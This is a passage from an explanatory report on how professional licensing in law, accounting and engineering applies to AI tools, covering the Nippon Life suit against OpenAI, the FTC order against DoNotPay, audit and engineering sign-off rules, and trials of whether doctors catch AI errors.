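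The two claims that don't depend on licensing, interference with contract and abuse of process, are also hard to prove. For interference, Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally induced the breach. It says that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre described the settlement to ChatGPT and because the company monitors conversations. But automated monitoring of a vast number of chats is very different from knowing about one insurance settlement. Inducement is harder to show because Dela Torre had told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case four days before she consulted the chatbot. Illinois courts read abuse of process narrowly, and filing a baseless suit or motion does not usually qualify. The subpoena she sent after the case had closed fits that claim better than most of her motions do.

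### Whether the rule protects an opponent

Unauthorized-practice rules mainly protect the person who receives bad advice. Here that person was Dela Torre, but the plaintiff is Nippon Life, which had its own lawyers throughout and never relied on anything ChatGPT wrote.

The Attorney Act treats unauthorized practice as contempt of court. It lists actual damages among the remedies but does not specify who may claim them. When an Illinois statute leaves that open, courts consider whether the plaintiff is in the group the legislature meant to protect and whether the injury is the kind it meant to prevent. *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 Illinois case, does not help the insurer, because the court explained that the limit on who may represent a litigant is "for his protection against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

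The insurer's best reply is that the rule also protects the courts, and that large numbers of meritless papers harm whoever has to answer them. *Robb* offers some support. The court there rejected a document because an unlicensed agent had signed it, and a rejected filing benefits the other side. But Dela Torre signed her own papers, as the law allows. Even if the insurer could have an improper filing thrown out, it would not follow that it could collect $10 million from whoever helped to write it.

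Judges can also protect an opponent by striking filings, fining the litigant or requiring permission before any new motion. These powers are of limited use against someone with little money, which may be why Nippon Life sued OpenAI instead. Still, the unlicensed-practice claim looks poorly suited to Nippon Life's complaint. Dela Torre would be a more natural plaintiff, as would the Illinois commission that disciplines lawyers, which can bring unauthorized-practice cases. Kahana, in the Stanford Law School post, would drop the licensing question and treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product.

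### What the Federal Trade Commission punished

DoNotPay began as a service for contesting parking tickets and later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 it planned to use its AI to give a defendant in traffic court arguments through an earpiece. Its founder, Joshua Browder, cancelled the experiment and said that state bar officials had threatened prosecution. The company kept selling subscriptions that let customers generate demand letters, court papers and other documents.

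In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired attorneys to check the quality of its documents. It also objected to a feature that promised to find legal violations on a small business's website given only an email address. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, which the FTC made final in early 2025, DoNotPay may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

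DoNotPay's offence was making a promise without testing it. The FTC did not have to show that any letter was legally wrong, and the order sets no minimum standard for future letters. DoNotPay can keep selling the same documents if it describes them more modestly, and it has to test the software against lawyers only if it wants to say that the software matches them. More modest advertising alone would not exempt a diagnostic program from the FDA's rules.

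Advertising law still has some effect. A company that can't call its product a lawyer will probably sell less of it, and customers may check its work more carefully. The FTC can also act without waiting for a customer to be harmed. Private plaintiffs have had more difficulty, and in 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a law firm's false-advertising suit against DoNotPay because the firm had not shown that it lost any business. But the payment the FTC obtained was small, and it came years after the first subscribers had sent their letters.

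### Licensing the firm or exempting the product

Some places have opened a lawful route for legal software, and they disagree about what the authorities should approve.

| Place | What the law permits | Check on quality before launch | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | An authorized law firm that works through software | The regulator reviews the firm's safeguards | The firm and its named solicitors |
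| Arizona | A law firm that non-lawyers own | The state supreme court licenses the business | The business, its compliance lawyer and its other lawyers |
| Utah | A named service under a court's waiver | A court office assesses the risk to consumers | The company, which must report data and complaints |
| Texas | Any legal software with the required disclaimer | None | The seller, if a customer can win a lawsuit |
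| Germany | Document generators that do not examine an individual case | None under the rules on legal services | The seller, under ordinary civil law |

English law reserves a short list of legal activities for licensed providers, including conducting litigation and appearing in court. Anyone may give general legal advice, so a chatbot that explains a settlement does not need a licence. Garfield AI needed one because it guides small businesses through the small claims court to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, authorised it in May 2025 as the first firm to provide legal services through AI.

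Garfield cannot propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented decisions too high. It also needs the client's approval for each step. Its co-founder, the lawyer Philip Young, planned to check every output at first and later only a sample, much as Doctronic plans to do with prescriptions. The regulator approved a firm that has insurance and solicitors the regulator can discipline, but did not certify the language model. A client who receives a bad claim form can therefore complain just as any other law firm's client can.

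**Arizona and Utah.** Since 2021 Arizona has licensed law firms with owners who are not lawyers, which lets a technology company raise money from investors and employ lawyers directly. LegalZoom obtained one of these licences that year. The licence does not allow software to practise law by itself. Utah's supreme court set up a programme in 2020, separate from the AI office behind Doctronic's pilot, that can allow this. The court may waive the ban on unauthorized practice for an approved service, including software with little or no lawyer involvement, as long as the company reports on results. The programme's office has recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. That rate is encouraging, but lawyers took part in many of those services, and clients may not recognize bad advice.

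The Texas exemption is the easiest to use because any developer can add the required warning the same day, but the warning does not improve the product. Legislators wrote the exemption for programs that filled in standard forms, and it is not certain that "computer software" covers a service that negotiates or argues for its user. North Carolina is more demanding. Since 2016 it has exempted interactive legal websites if a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed every blank template and the company does not disclaim liability. A will-writing site can meet those conditions, but a chatbot that composes each document afresh has no blank template for a lawyer to review.

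**Germany.** The Hamburg bar association sued the publisher Wolters Kluwer over Smartlaw, an online generator that assembled contracts from standard clauses according to the customer's answers. German law requires permission to provide legal services, which it defines as work on another person's specific affairs that calls for a legal examination of the individual case. In September 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Smartlaw did not provide a legal service, because its clauses were written in advance for typical situations and customers did not expect anyone to examine their individual cases. The court compared the generator to a book of forms.

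That is close to the opposite of *Janson*, on similar facts. The American judge treated the product as a finished document fitted to the customer, while the German court treated it as a standard text that the customer had selected. The German reasoning protects questionnaires more than chatbots. A user who uploads a lawyer's letter and asks what to do about it does expect the software to examine an individual case, so a German court could find that this needs permission without departing from *Smartlaw*.

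Of these approaches, authorizing the firm best preserves the accountability clients have now, because it gives the regulator someone to question and the client someone to sue. It works well for a narrow service like Garfield but would be much harder to apply to ChatGPT, which answers legal questions as a small part of what it does, in jurisdictions with different rules. Requiring a supervising lawyer for every such answer would in practice ban them.

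### Access to justice and the cost of bad filings

The case for looser rules starts with how few people can get a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans received no help or too little help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In 2025, people representing themselves brought half of all new cases in the federal appeals courts, according to Pierga. A tenant who was never going to have a lawyer may be far better off filing a mediocre answer drafted by a chatbot than missing the deadline, so comparing the chatbot with a good lawyer is misleading in such cases.

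Many litigants already use AI. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Detection software makes mistakes, and the figure doesn't measure the filings' quality. But it suggests that a ban on legal chatbots would deprive many people of a tool they use.

The evidence of harm is more vivid but no more complete. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal in which only two of 24 case citations appeared to be genuine. He said he had relied on an online consultant who claimed to be a lawyer. A litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900. Courts write opinions about filings that go wrong, so such cases can't show how often AI helps someone file a sound claim. Opponents also bear costs, which a litigant with a chatbot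 can impose almost for free. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), an article by two lawyers at a firm that advises businesses, recommends that companies prepare standard responses to AI-drafted suits.

Nobody has measured well whether self-represented people with a chatbot do better in court than similar people without one. Until someone does, sensible rules will distinguish by risk. A program that explains a deadline or fills in a small-claims form can do a lot of good, and a clerk or judge will catch many of its errors. Advice to fire a lawyer or reopen a settlement can harm the user far more, and no official sees it before the user acts. Some courts have begun to offer safer help themselves. Alaska's court system, for example, worked with the company LawDroid on a chatbot for people without lawyers.

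For now, the risk falls mostly on the user. In January 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois declined to punish a litigant whose filings seemed to cite cases invented by AI, but warned that people who represent themselves must still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. A lawyer who files invented cases can be fined and disciplined, and the client can sue for malpractice. Someone who relies on a chatbot instead can be fined personally and has no licensing board to complain to about its advice.

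## Accounting and engineering: rules that attach to a signature

Nippon Life could accuse OpenAI of practising law because American states reserve legal advice for lawyers. Nobody could bring a similar case over software that keeps a shop's books, because the law leaves most accounting work open to anyone. It reserves the audit opinion, a signed statement by an independent accountant on whether a company's financial statements are fair. Engineering law reserves more, but unlicensed people may do nearly all the drawing and calculating if a licensed engineer directs the work and seals the result.

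AI can therefore take over most of the labour in both professions while a licensed person still signs. How much control the licensing board keeps depends on what that person must do before signing and whether anyone would notice if they skipped it.

### Audit, tax and bookkeeping

American law treats the main kinds of accounting work very differently:

| Work | Who may do it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
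| Bookkeeping and business advice | Anyone | No dedicated regulator |
| Preparing tax returns for pay | Anyone with a federal preparer number, though a few states require more | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), mostly after filing |
| Representing a taxpayer before the IRS | Mainly lawyers, certified public accountants (CPAs) and agents licensed by the IRS | The IRS and, for lawyers and CPAs, their licensing boards |
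| Auditing a private company | A licensed CPA firm | State boards of accountancy, with periodic review by other CPAs |
| Auditing a listed company | A licensed CPA firm that has also registered with the federal audit regulator | State boards and two federal bodies |

A state board can discipline a CPA for careless bookkeeping, but it has no power over an unlicensed bookkeeper who makes the same mistakes. If a business replaces that bookkeeper with AI, no board loses any authority. The AI's seller only has to avoid holding the program out as licensed, for example by calling it a certified public accountant.

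Audits are different because investors who have never met the auditor rely on them. In 1933, when the US Senate was considering mandatory company audits, Colonel Arthur Carter of the New York accountants' society argued that independent accountants should do them rather than government ones. A senator asked who would audit the auditors, and Carter answered, "our conscience". George Botic, a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), retold the story in an April 2026 speech, *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had shown that auditors' consciences were not enough to keep audits reliable.

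The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects them and can punish them. In 2025 its staff carried out more than 200 firm inspections and examined parts of over 880 audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, oversees the PCAOB and approves its standards. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets auditing standards and inspects the audits of the most important companies.

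### What audit regulators require when AI gathers evidence

None of these bodies approves AI tools before audit firms use them. American regulators mostly apply older rules about people. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the partner in charge of an audit is responsible for the whole engagement and must supervise the team's work. That standard was designed for a team of accountants. If software reads the contracts and tests the payments, the partner has fewer people to supervise but is still responsible for the whole engagement.

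The PCAOB amended its evidence standards in 2024 to cover "technology-assisted analysis", such as a program that searches every transaction for anomalies. Auditors must investigate the items the analysis identifies and decide whether they point to errors in the accounts or weak controls. They must also evaluate the reliability of outside information that the company passes to them electronically, such as a bank statement. These rules apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). But the amendments do not specifically address AI, or how a firm should decide whether a tool is fit to use, according to the Federal Register notice (2024).

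Inspectors have still found fault with firms' use of AI. An overview by an accountant for CalCPA, the California CPA society, reports that some firms used AI to flag suspicious journal entries without recording how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they handled false alarms. That is a deficiency even if the AI was right, because an experienced auditor reading the file later has to be able to follow the work. A note saying "AI tool was used" would not be enough under the equivalent rule for private companies.

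More specific American guidance has been slow to arrive. The American Institute of CPAs, whose standards govern private-company audits, issued a practice aid in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid covers both the auditor's own AI and the client's, and advises auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, its staff were still developing guidance in November on what the agency now calls "super intelligence".

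Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said the agency had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, told CFO Brew, in *The PCAOB should not be a black box, chair says*, that he was surprised by its "lack of investment in technology". This matters because inspectors who can't examine a firm's AI system have to rely on what the firm wrote about it.

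Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, published guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits on March 30, 2026, and described it as the first from any audit regulator (FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026)). Agentic AI pursues a goal through several steps without a person directing each one. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three ways an AI tool can damage an audit. The output may be wrong, the auditor may misuse a correct output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even if everyone follows it.

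To reduce the first risk, the FRC suggests that a firm certify each tool for a particular use. The firm would examine the tool's inputs and design, then test it on ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses. It might recertify the tool after a significant update or before using it for a different task. This resembles the FDA's approach to medical devices, except that the firm that wants to use the tool also certifies it.

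How much a person has to check depends on the task. In one of the FRC's illustrations, a language model summarizes the minutes of a client's board meetings, and the auditor must also read the minutes. In another, software reads all of a client's sales contracts, looks for terms that make errors in reported revenue more likely, and gives each contract a risk score. The auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. They consider whether the results fit what they know about the client, but they don't review how the software scored each contract. If the software gives a risky contract a low score, auditors following this procedure may never read it.

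The FRC reasons that an auditor can tolerate more mistakes from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. Auditors have always tested samples and left most contracts unread, and a program that reads all of them imperfectly may choose a better sample. The argument is sensible, but it relies on the firm's tests being realistic. A tool that did well on retailers' contracts could do badly on a shipbuilder's, so the firm would need to have tested both. An FRC factsheet states that if the audit fails, the firm and the partner are still fully responsible for its quality.

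Botic doubts that partners will always be able to exercise that responsibility. Junior auditors learn judgment by doing the basic procedures that AI is taking over, and in a few years some of them will be reviewing AI's work without having done it themselves. He can imagine AI performing an entire audit, but asked whether it should. Logothetis seems to think it shouldn't. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports his view that AI can do only part of an auditor's job. Neither view is a rule, but a listed company must have an opinion from an independent registered firm, so a software company can't sell an audit opinion from its chatbot.

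### Tax preparers and Loving v. IRS

In 2011 the IRS tried to license paid tax preparers. Its rules would have required hundreds of thousands of them to pass an exam, pay an annual fee and take 15 hours of continuing education a year. CPAs and lawyers were exempt. Sabina Loving, who ran a small tax business in Chicago, and two other preparers sued.

The IRS tried to regulate tax preparers under an 1884 statute that lets the Treasury regulate the practice of "representatives" who appear before it. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that tax preparers are not representatives, because they help fill in a return but have no authority to act for the taxpayer. The court also ruled that preparing a return is not practice before the agency, since there is usually no dispute at that stage. The IRS replaced its plan with a voluntary education programme.

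An AI tax preparer therefore doesn't displace a federal licensing board, and in most states it doesn't displace a state board either. Oregon does license tax preparers, so a company selling AI preparation there could face the same questions about unauthorized practice as a company selling legal advice. The 2011 IRS rules would have had little effect on software even if the IRS had won, because they applied to individuals who prepared returns for pay, and a taxpayer who uses a program at home is still the preparer.

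In 2014 the Government Accountability Office sent undercover investigators to 19 paid tax preparers, and only two calculated the correct refund. The sample was tiny and did not represent preparers as a whole, but the result is a reason to compare tax software with the preparers people actually use rather than with a good accountant.

Some duties apply without a licence. Paid tax preparers must sign the return, include their federal number and pay penalties if they take unreasonable positions. The tax code exempts anyone who provides only "typing, reproducing, or other mechanical assistance". An AI that decides whether a spare bedroom counts as a home office does more than that. The IRS ruled in 1985 that a computer service making substantive tax decisions could be a preparer, so the seller of such an AI might be one too. But a return made with home software usually carries only the taxpayer's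 signature, and the Tax Court has usually refused to excuse taxpayers from penalties for errors they blamed on their software.

The IRS tests software that files returns electronically by having the developer submit sample returns. The test shows that the program can produce and send a return in the right form, but not that it gives good advice about what to put in the return.

### Responsible charge

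Engineers take responsibility for a design by putting their seal on it. States generally base their rules on the *Model Law* (2023), a template from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards. Under the model law, the engineer who seals a design must have been in responsible charge of the work. According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), this means direct control and personal supervision. For example, an engineer may seal a bridge design that other people drew only if the engineer directed them.

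States define this differently. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work to the definition. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show control, including setting the method, communicating with clients and correcting errors in the calculations. A rule in the Florida Administrative Register requires the engineer to be able to review the design at any time during its development and to have personal knowledge of the technical abilities of the people working on it.

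Florida's requirements suit an office where an engineer supervises a graduate's work in person as it develops. An AI system may turn a brief into finished drawings within minutes, which leaves little development to supervise. An engineer learns what a graduate can do by working with them, but someone has to test an AI system to know what it can do, and test it again when the developer changes the model. North Carolina's board removed the word "employee" from its rule in 2024 (NCBELS, 2024). That may make the rule easier to apply to software, although the engineer must still have full professional knowledge and control of the work.

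Texas's board addressed AI in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024) after numerous inquiries from its licensees. It called AI a tool and concluded that its existing rules were adequate. Engineers may use it if they review the output for completeness and accuracy, already have the competence the project requires and protect their clients' data.

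The National Society of Professional Engineers is stricter. In its view, an engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them is not in responsible charge. If an engineer receives a finished design from an AI system and spends two weeks recalculating every load, they have followed the Texas board's advice about review but may still fail the society's test because they had no part in the design.

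In Florida, an engineer who takes over another engineer's sealed design may adopt it, but must be able to prove that they have recreated all the work. That would be a sensible standard for AI designs too, because it protects the public about as well as supervision from the start. However, recreating the work removes much of the saving that made the AI attractive.

### Case 24-02

NSPE's ethics board applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. NSPE is a membership body, so the opinion does not bind any licensing board, but it describes in detail how engineers think the seal should work.

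"Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI program, which drafted the report, and used an AI drafting tool for the plans. Engineer A had never used the software before.

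Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, compared its key facts with journal articles and sealed it as a draft, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied with it. However, the client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The ethics board decided that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control because Engineer A had checked it carefully. It found that using AI for the plans was not wrong in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output. The board compared AI to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set the constraints, question the recommendations and accept a solution only after understanding it.

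This is good advice, but the board did not apply the society's definition consistently. It approved of the report mainly because Engineer A had thoroughly reviewed the AI's draft, yet the society says that reviewing work after it has been drafted cannot amount to responsible charge. Engineer A had also gathered the material, refined the prompts and monitored the site for over a year, which arguably counts as being involved from the beginning. If that is enough, an engineer can satisfy the test by writing careful instructions and then checking the result, and the board's position differs little from the Texas opinion.

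The ethics board also criticized Engineer A for uploading the client's information without permission, and compared using an "open-source" AI interface to publishing the data. That comparison is doubtful because open-source software can run on an engineer's own computer. Confidentiality depends on where the data goes. In its discussion, the board treated AI as a contributor that deserved credit, but it concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. A client may therefore not know that a sealed design came from AI.

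### The building official's check

In most of the United States, an owner with sealed plans must still get a permit from a local building official before starting to build. The official's staff compare the plans with the building code and later inspect the construction. A permit does not excuse violations that the staff missed, so the engineer remains responsible. But the staff work for the public, and the designer can't choose a more lenient reviewer, at least where the law does not allow private reviewers.

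Plan reviewers rarely repeat the whole structural analysis. They can confirm that a staircase is wide enough or that the engineer used the right wind speed, but for much of the rest they rely on the engineer's seal. The engineer's check and the city's review support each other less than they seem to, because the engineer may expect the city to catch mistakes that the city assumes the engineer has already caught.

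Software has begun to do some of the reviewers' work. After the January 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles, California arranged for the city and county to use a program from the company Archistar that compares house plans with zoning and building rules. A 2022 California law requires many cities and counties to offer automated permits for home solar panels. One platform they can use, SolarAPP+, checks the application against fixed rules and issues the permit at once if it complies. An inspector still visits after the panels are installed.

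Solar panels on a roof are a good candidate for this, because installations are similar and the rules are easy to state. A six-storey apartment block is harder. If AI designs the block and the city also reviews it with AI, the two systems may share a blind spot, such as an unusual soil condition that neither was trained to recognize. Designers may also be able to run the city's software themselves and adjust the plans until they pass. Passing would then be weaker evidence that the design is safe.

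Cities could keep the checks independent by using different software from the designers and having an engineer review a random sample of approved plans in full. British Columbia's engineering regulator already has a rule that would help. Engineers must have another qualified engineer independently review their structural designs before construction, and must document the review. The province adopted the rule for human designers, but it applies equally well when an engineer has relied on AI.

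### A signature after ten minutes

Suppose an AI system produces a sound design for the apartment block, and an engineer scrolls through the drawings for ten minutes and seals them. The engineer has broken the rule on responsible charge, even though the building is safe. North Carolina forbids engineers to seal any plan they did not directly control and personally supervise, with no exception for good plans. Texas requires the engineer to check that the design is complete and accurate, which the engineer could not have done in ten minutes for a design of that size.

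Probably nobody would find out. The city would receive a sealed set of plans that complied with the code, and it has no reason to ask how long the engineer spent on them. The client would have a safe building, delivered early. Engineering boards rely heavily on complaints, and nobody here would have a reason to complain. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* requires engineers to keep records showing that they gave regular and effective supervision, but those records would reveal the problem only if somebody asked for them.

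AI could make such cases easier to prove. A design program can log when it finished the drawings, and a digital seal can record when the engineer applied it. A board that compared the two times, or noticed that one engineer had sealed thirty buildings in a week, would have good evidence before any building collapsed. The board would need the legal power to collect those logs and staff with time to read them.

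If a design is unsound, investigators can tell from the seal which engineer is responsible. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator's drawings had changed the way the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a connection, and the engineers had approved those drawings without calculating whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and the engineer whose seal was on the drawings. A state appeals court upheld the decision and rejected the argument that they could leave the connection to the fabricator. That argument would be no stronger for an engineer who left the connection to an AI system.

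Suppose AI gathers the evidence for a listed company's audit, completes the file and finds no errors, and the partner signs after ten minutes. Even if the accounts are accurate, the audit report is false in one respect, because it states that the auditor followed the PCAOB's standards, which require supervision and due professional care. Amendments made in 2024 clarify that the partner's duty of care extends to reviewing the audit (Federal Register, 2024). A second partner must also review the engagement before the firm issues its report, so at least two people would have to neglect their work for this to happen.

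Violations are more likely to be discovered in auditing than in engineering because PCAOB inspectors choose audits to examine without waiting for a complaint. The audit file must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and inspectors can compare those entries with the partners' time records. But inspectors examine only parts of some audits. They also rely on the file, and AI is very good at producing complete, tidy files.

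People have faked audit files without AI. In 2024 the SEC shut down the audit firm BF Borgers after finding that its staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. More than 1,500 company filings had relied on the firm's work. An AI system could write new, plausible papers for every client, which would be much harder to spot than copies.

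An engineer or auditor might object that a signer who breaks the rules with a ten-minute review has done no harm. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than a human team, a longer review adds cost and perhaps new errors. The FRC accepts a version of this argument in its contract example, where nobody checks each of the software's scores. But it expects the firm to test the tool for that use, decide in advance how much review it needs and watch for problems afterwards. A partner who signs on a hunch that the software is good has done none of that. Engineering boards could adopt the same approach for routine designs, but someone outside the designer's firm would have to confirm the tests, and the boards currently have no system for approving software. Researchers have separately tested how well people detect AI's mistakes when they do look carefully.

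### Where the law requires no signature

Some engineering work doesn't require a licensed engineer. Many states let people design ordinary houses without one. Most also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the people who design a washing machine usually need no licence. If the manufacturer gives their work to AI, the engineering board loses no authority, and product-safety rules and lawsuits over defective products still protect buyers.

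A state board can regulate engineering and land surveying work even when it carries no seal, because states require a licence to practise these professions, not only to sign the work. North Carolina's board told a drone company, 360 Virtual Drone Services, that it could not sell aerial maps containing measurement data without a surveyor's licence. The company argued that the maps were protected speech, but a federal appeals court upheld the restriction in 2024. A company that sold AI structural designs directly to developers could expect a similar restriction, even if it stated clearly that no engineer had been involved.

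General chatbots are harder for a licensing board to regulate. A homeowner who wants to remove a kitchen wall can upload a photograph of it and ask whether it supports the floor above. If the answer is no, a building official may be the first trained person to consider the question, and only if the homeowner applies for a permit before removing the wall.

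## Does review by a licensed human keep the licensing board in charge?

The usual answer to these problems is to have a licensed person check the AI's work. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor approves every renewal, and Texas lets engineers use AI if they review the output. If something goes wrong, the board still has someone to question and discipline.

But boards exist to prevent bad work as well as to punish it. Review prevents bad work only if the reviewer can detect the AI's errors, has time to look for them, is free to disagree and controls what reaches the client. Researchers have mostly tested whether reviewers can detect errors, and mostly in doctors.

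### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations on three of the six cases.

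The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If all of the harm came from the three cases with planted errors, the adjusted drop in those cases was about 28 points.

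The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice helped the participants greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been unaided.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes,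 but that might lead readers to trust it more.

One remedy is to show reviewers the AI's sources, as the FDA recommends for software that advises doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

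The citations made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the citations were. Still, the results cast doubt on whether a doctor who can check the sources will catch the mistakes. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

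### Where doctors and AI did better together

AI assistance looks much better in other trials. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each case, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. Specialists who did not know which assessments were AI-assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

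The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. AMIE often corrected itself when they challenged it, which is how review is supposed to work. But the 6.5% figure excludes any inventions they didn't notice.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. In the group that answered first, seeing the AI's opinion improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

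These results are compatible with the trial in Pakistan. If the AI is usually right, doctors who defer to it will do better on average, even if they seldom notice its mistakes. The cardiology trial and the GPT-4 trial mainly show that AI improves doctors' work. A board that relies on human review needs to know whether doctors improve the AI's work, and the evidence that they do is much weaker. In the GPT-4 trial, the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group of doctors using it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

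Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found a clearer gap when they asked 101 US doctors to write treatment plans for cases that general practitioners had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors still scored below leading AI models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions. If they had included everything useful the AI offered, they would have beaten it. One exception to this pattern is *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which students with a language model did better than either the students or the model alone.

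More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. The study also found that a strong model from another company could catch some of an AI's errors. A hospital that cared only about the error rate might therefore replace the reviewing doctor with a second AI, which no licensing board could discipline.

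### Time, freedom and control

The doctors in Pakistan had about twelve minutes per case, and those in the GPT-4 trial took about eleven. Doctors work much faster in ordinary practice. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, which works out at 36 seconds each.

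Review can work when there is time for it and something to check against. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Employers usually buy such software to save time. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors say that AI drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Careful checking reduces that saving, so employers have a reason to discourage it.

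The doctors in Pakistan deferred to ChatGPT voluntarily, but reviewers can also face pressure at work not to disagree with an algorithm. In 2023 STAT reported that NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said the algorithm was only a guide. Even so, reviewers will probably disagree less often if they have to justify every disagreement but never an agreement.

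A doctor who reviews prescription renewals can reject one, but usually can't change the model, its questions or the number of renewals waiting. Engineering's rule on responsible charge requires more control than this, at least as written.

### Invented citations in court

Court cases show how review works outside the laboratory. With a legal database, a lawyer can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, and lawyers have known since 2023 that chatbots invent cases. That year, lawyers suing the airline Avianca cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

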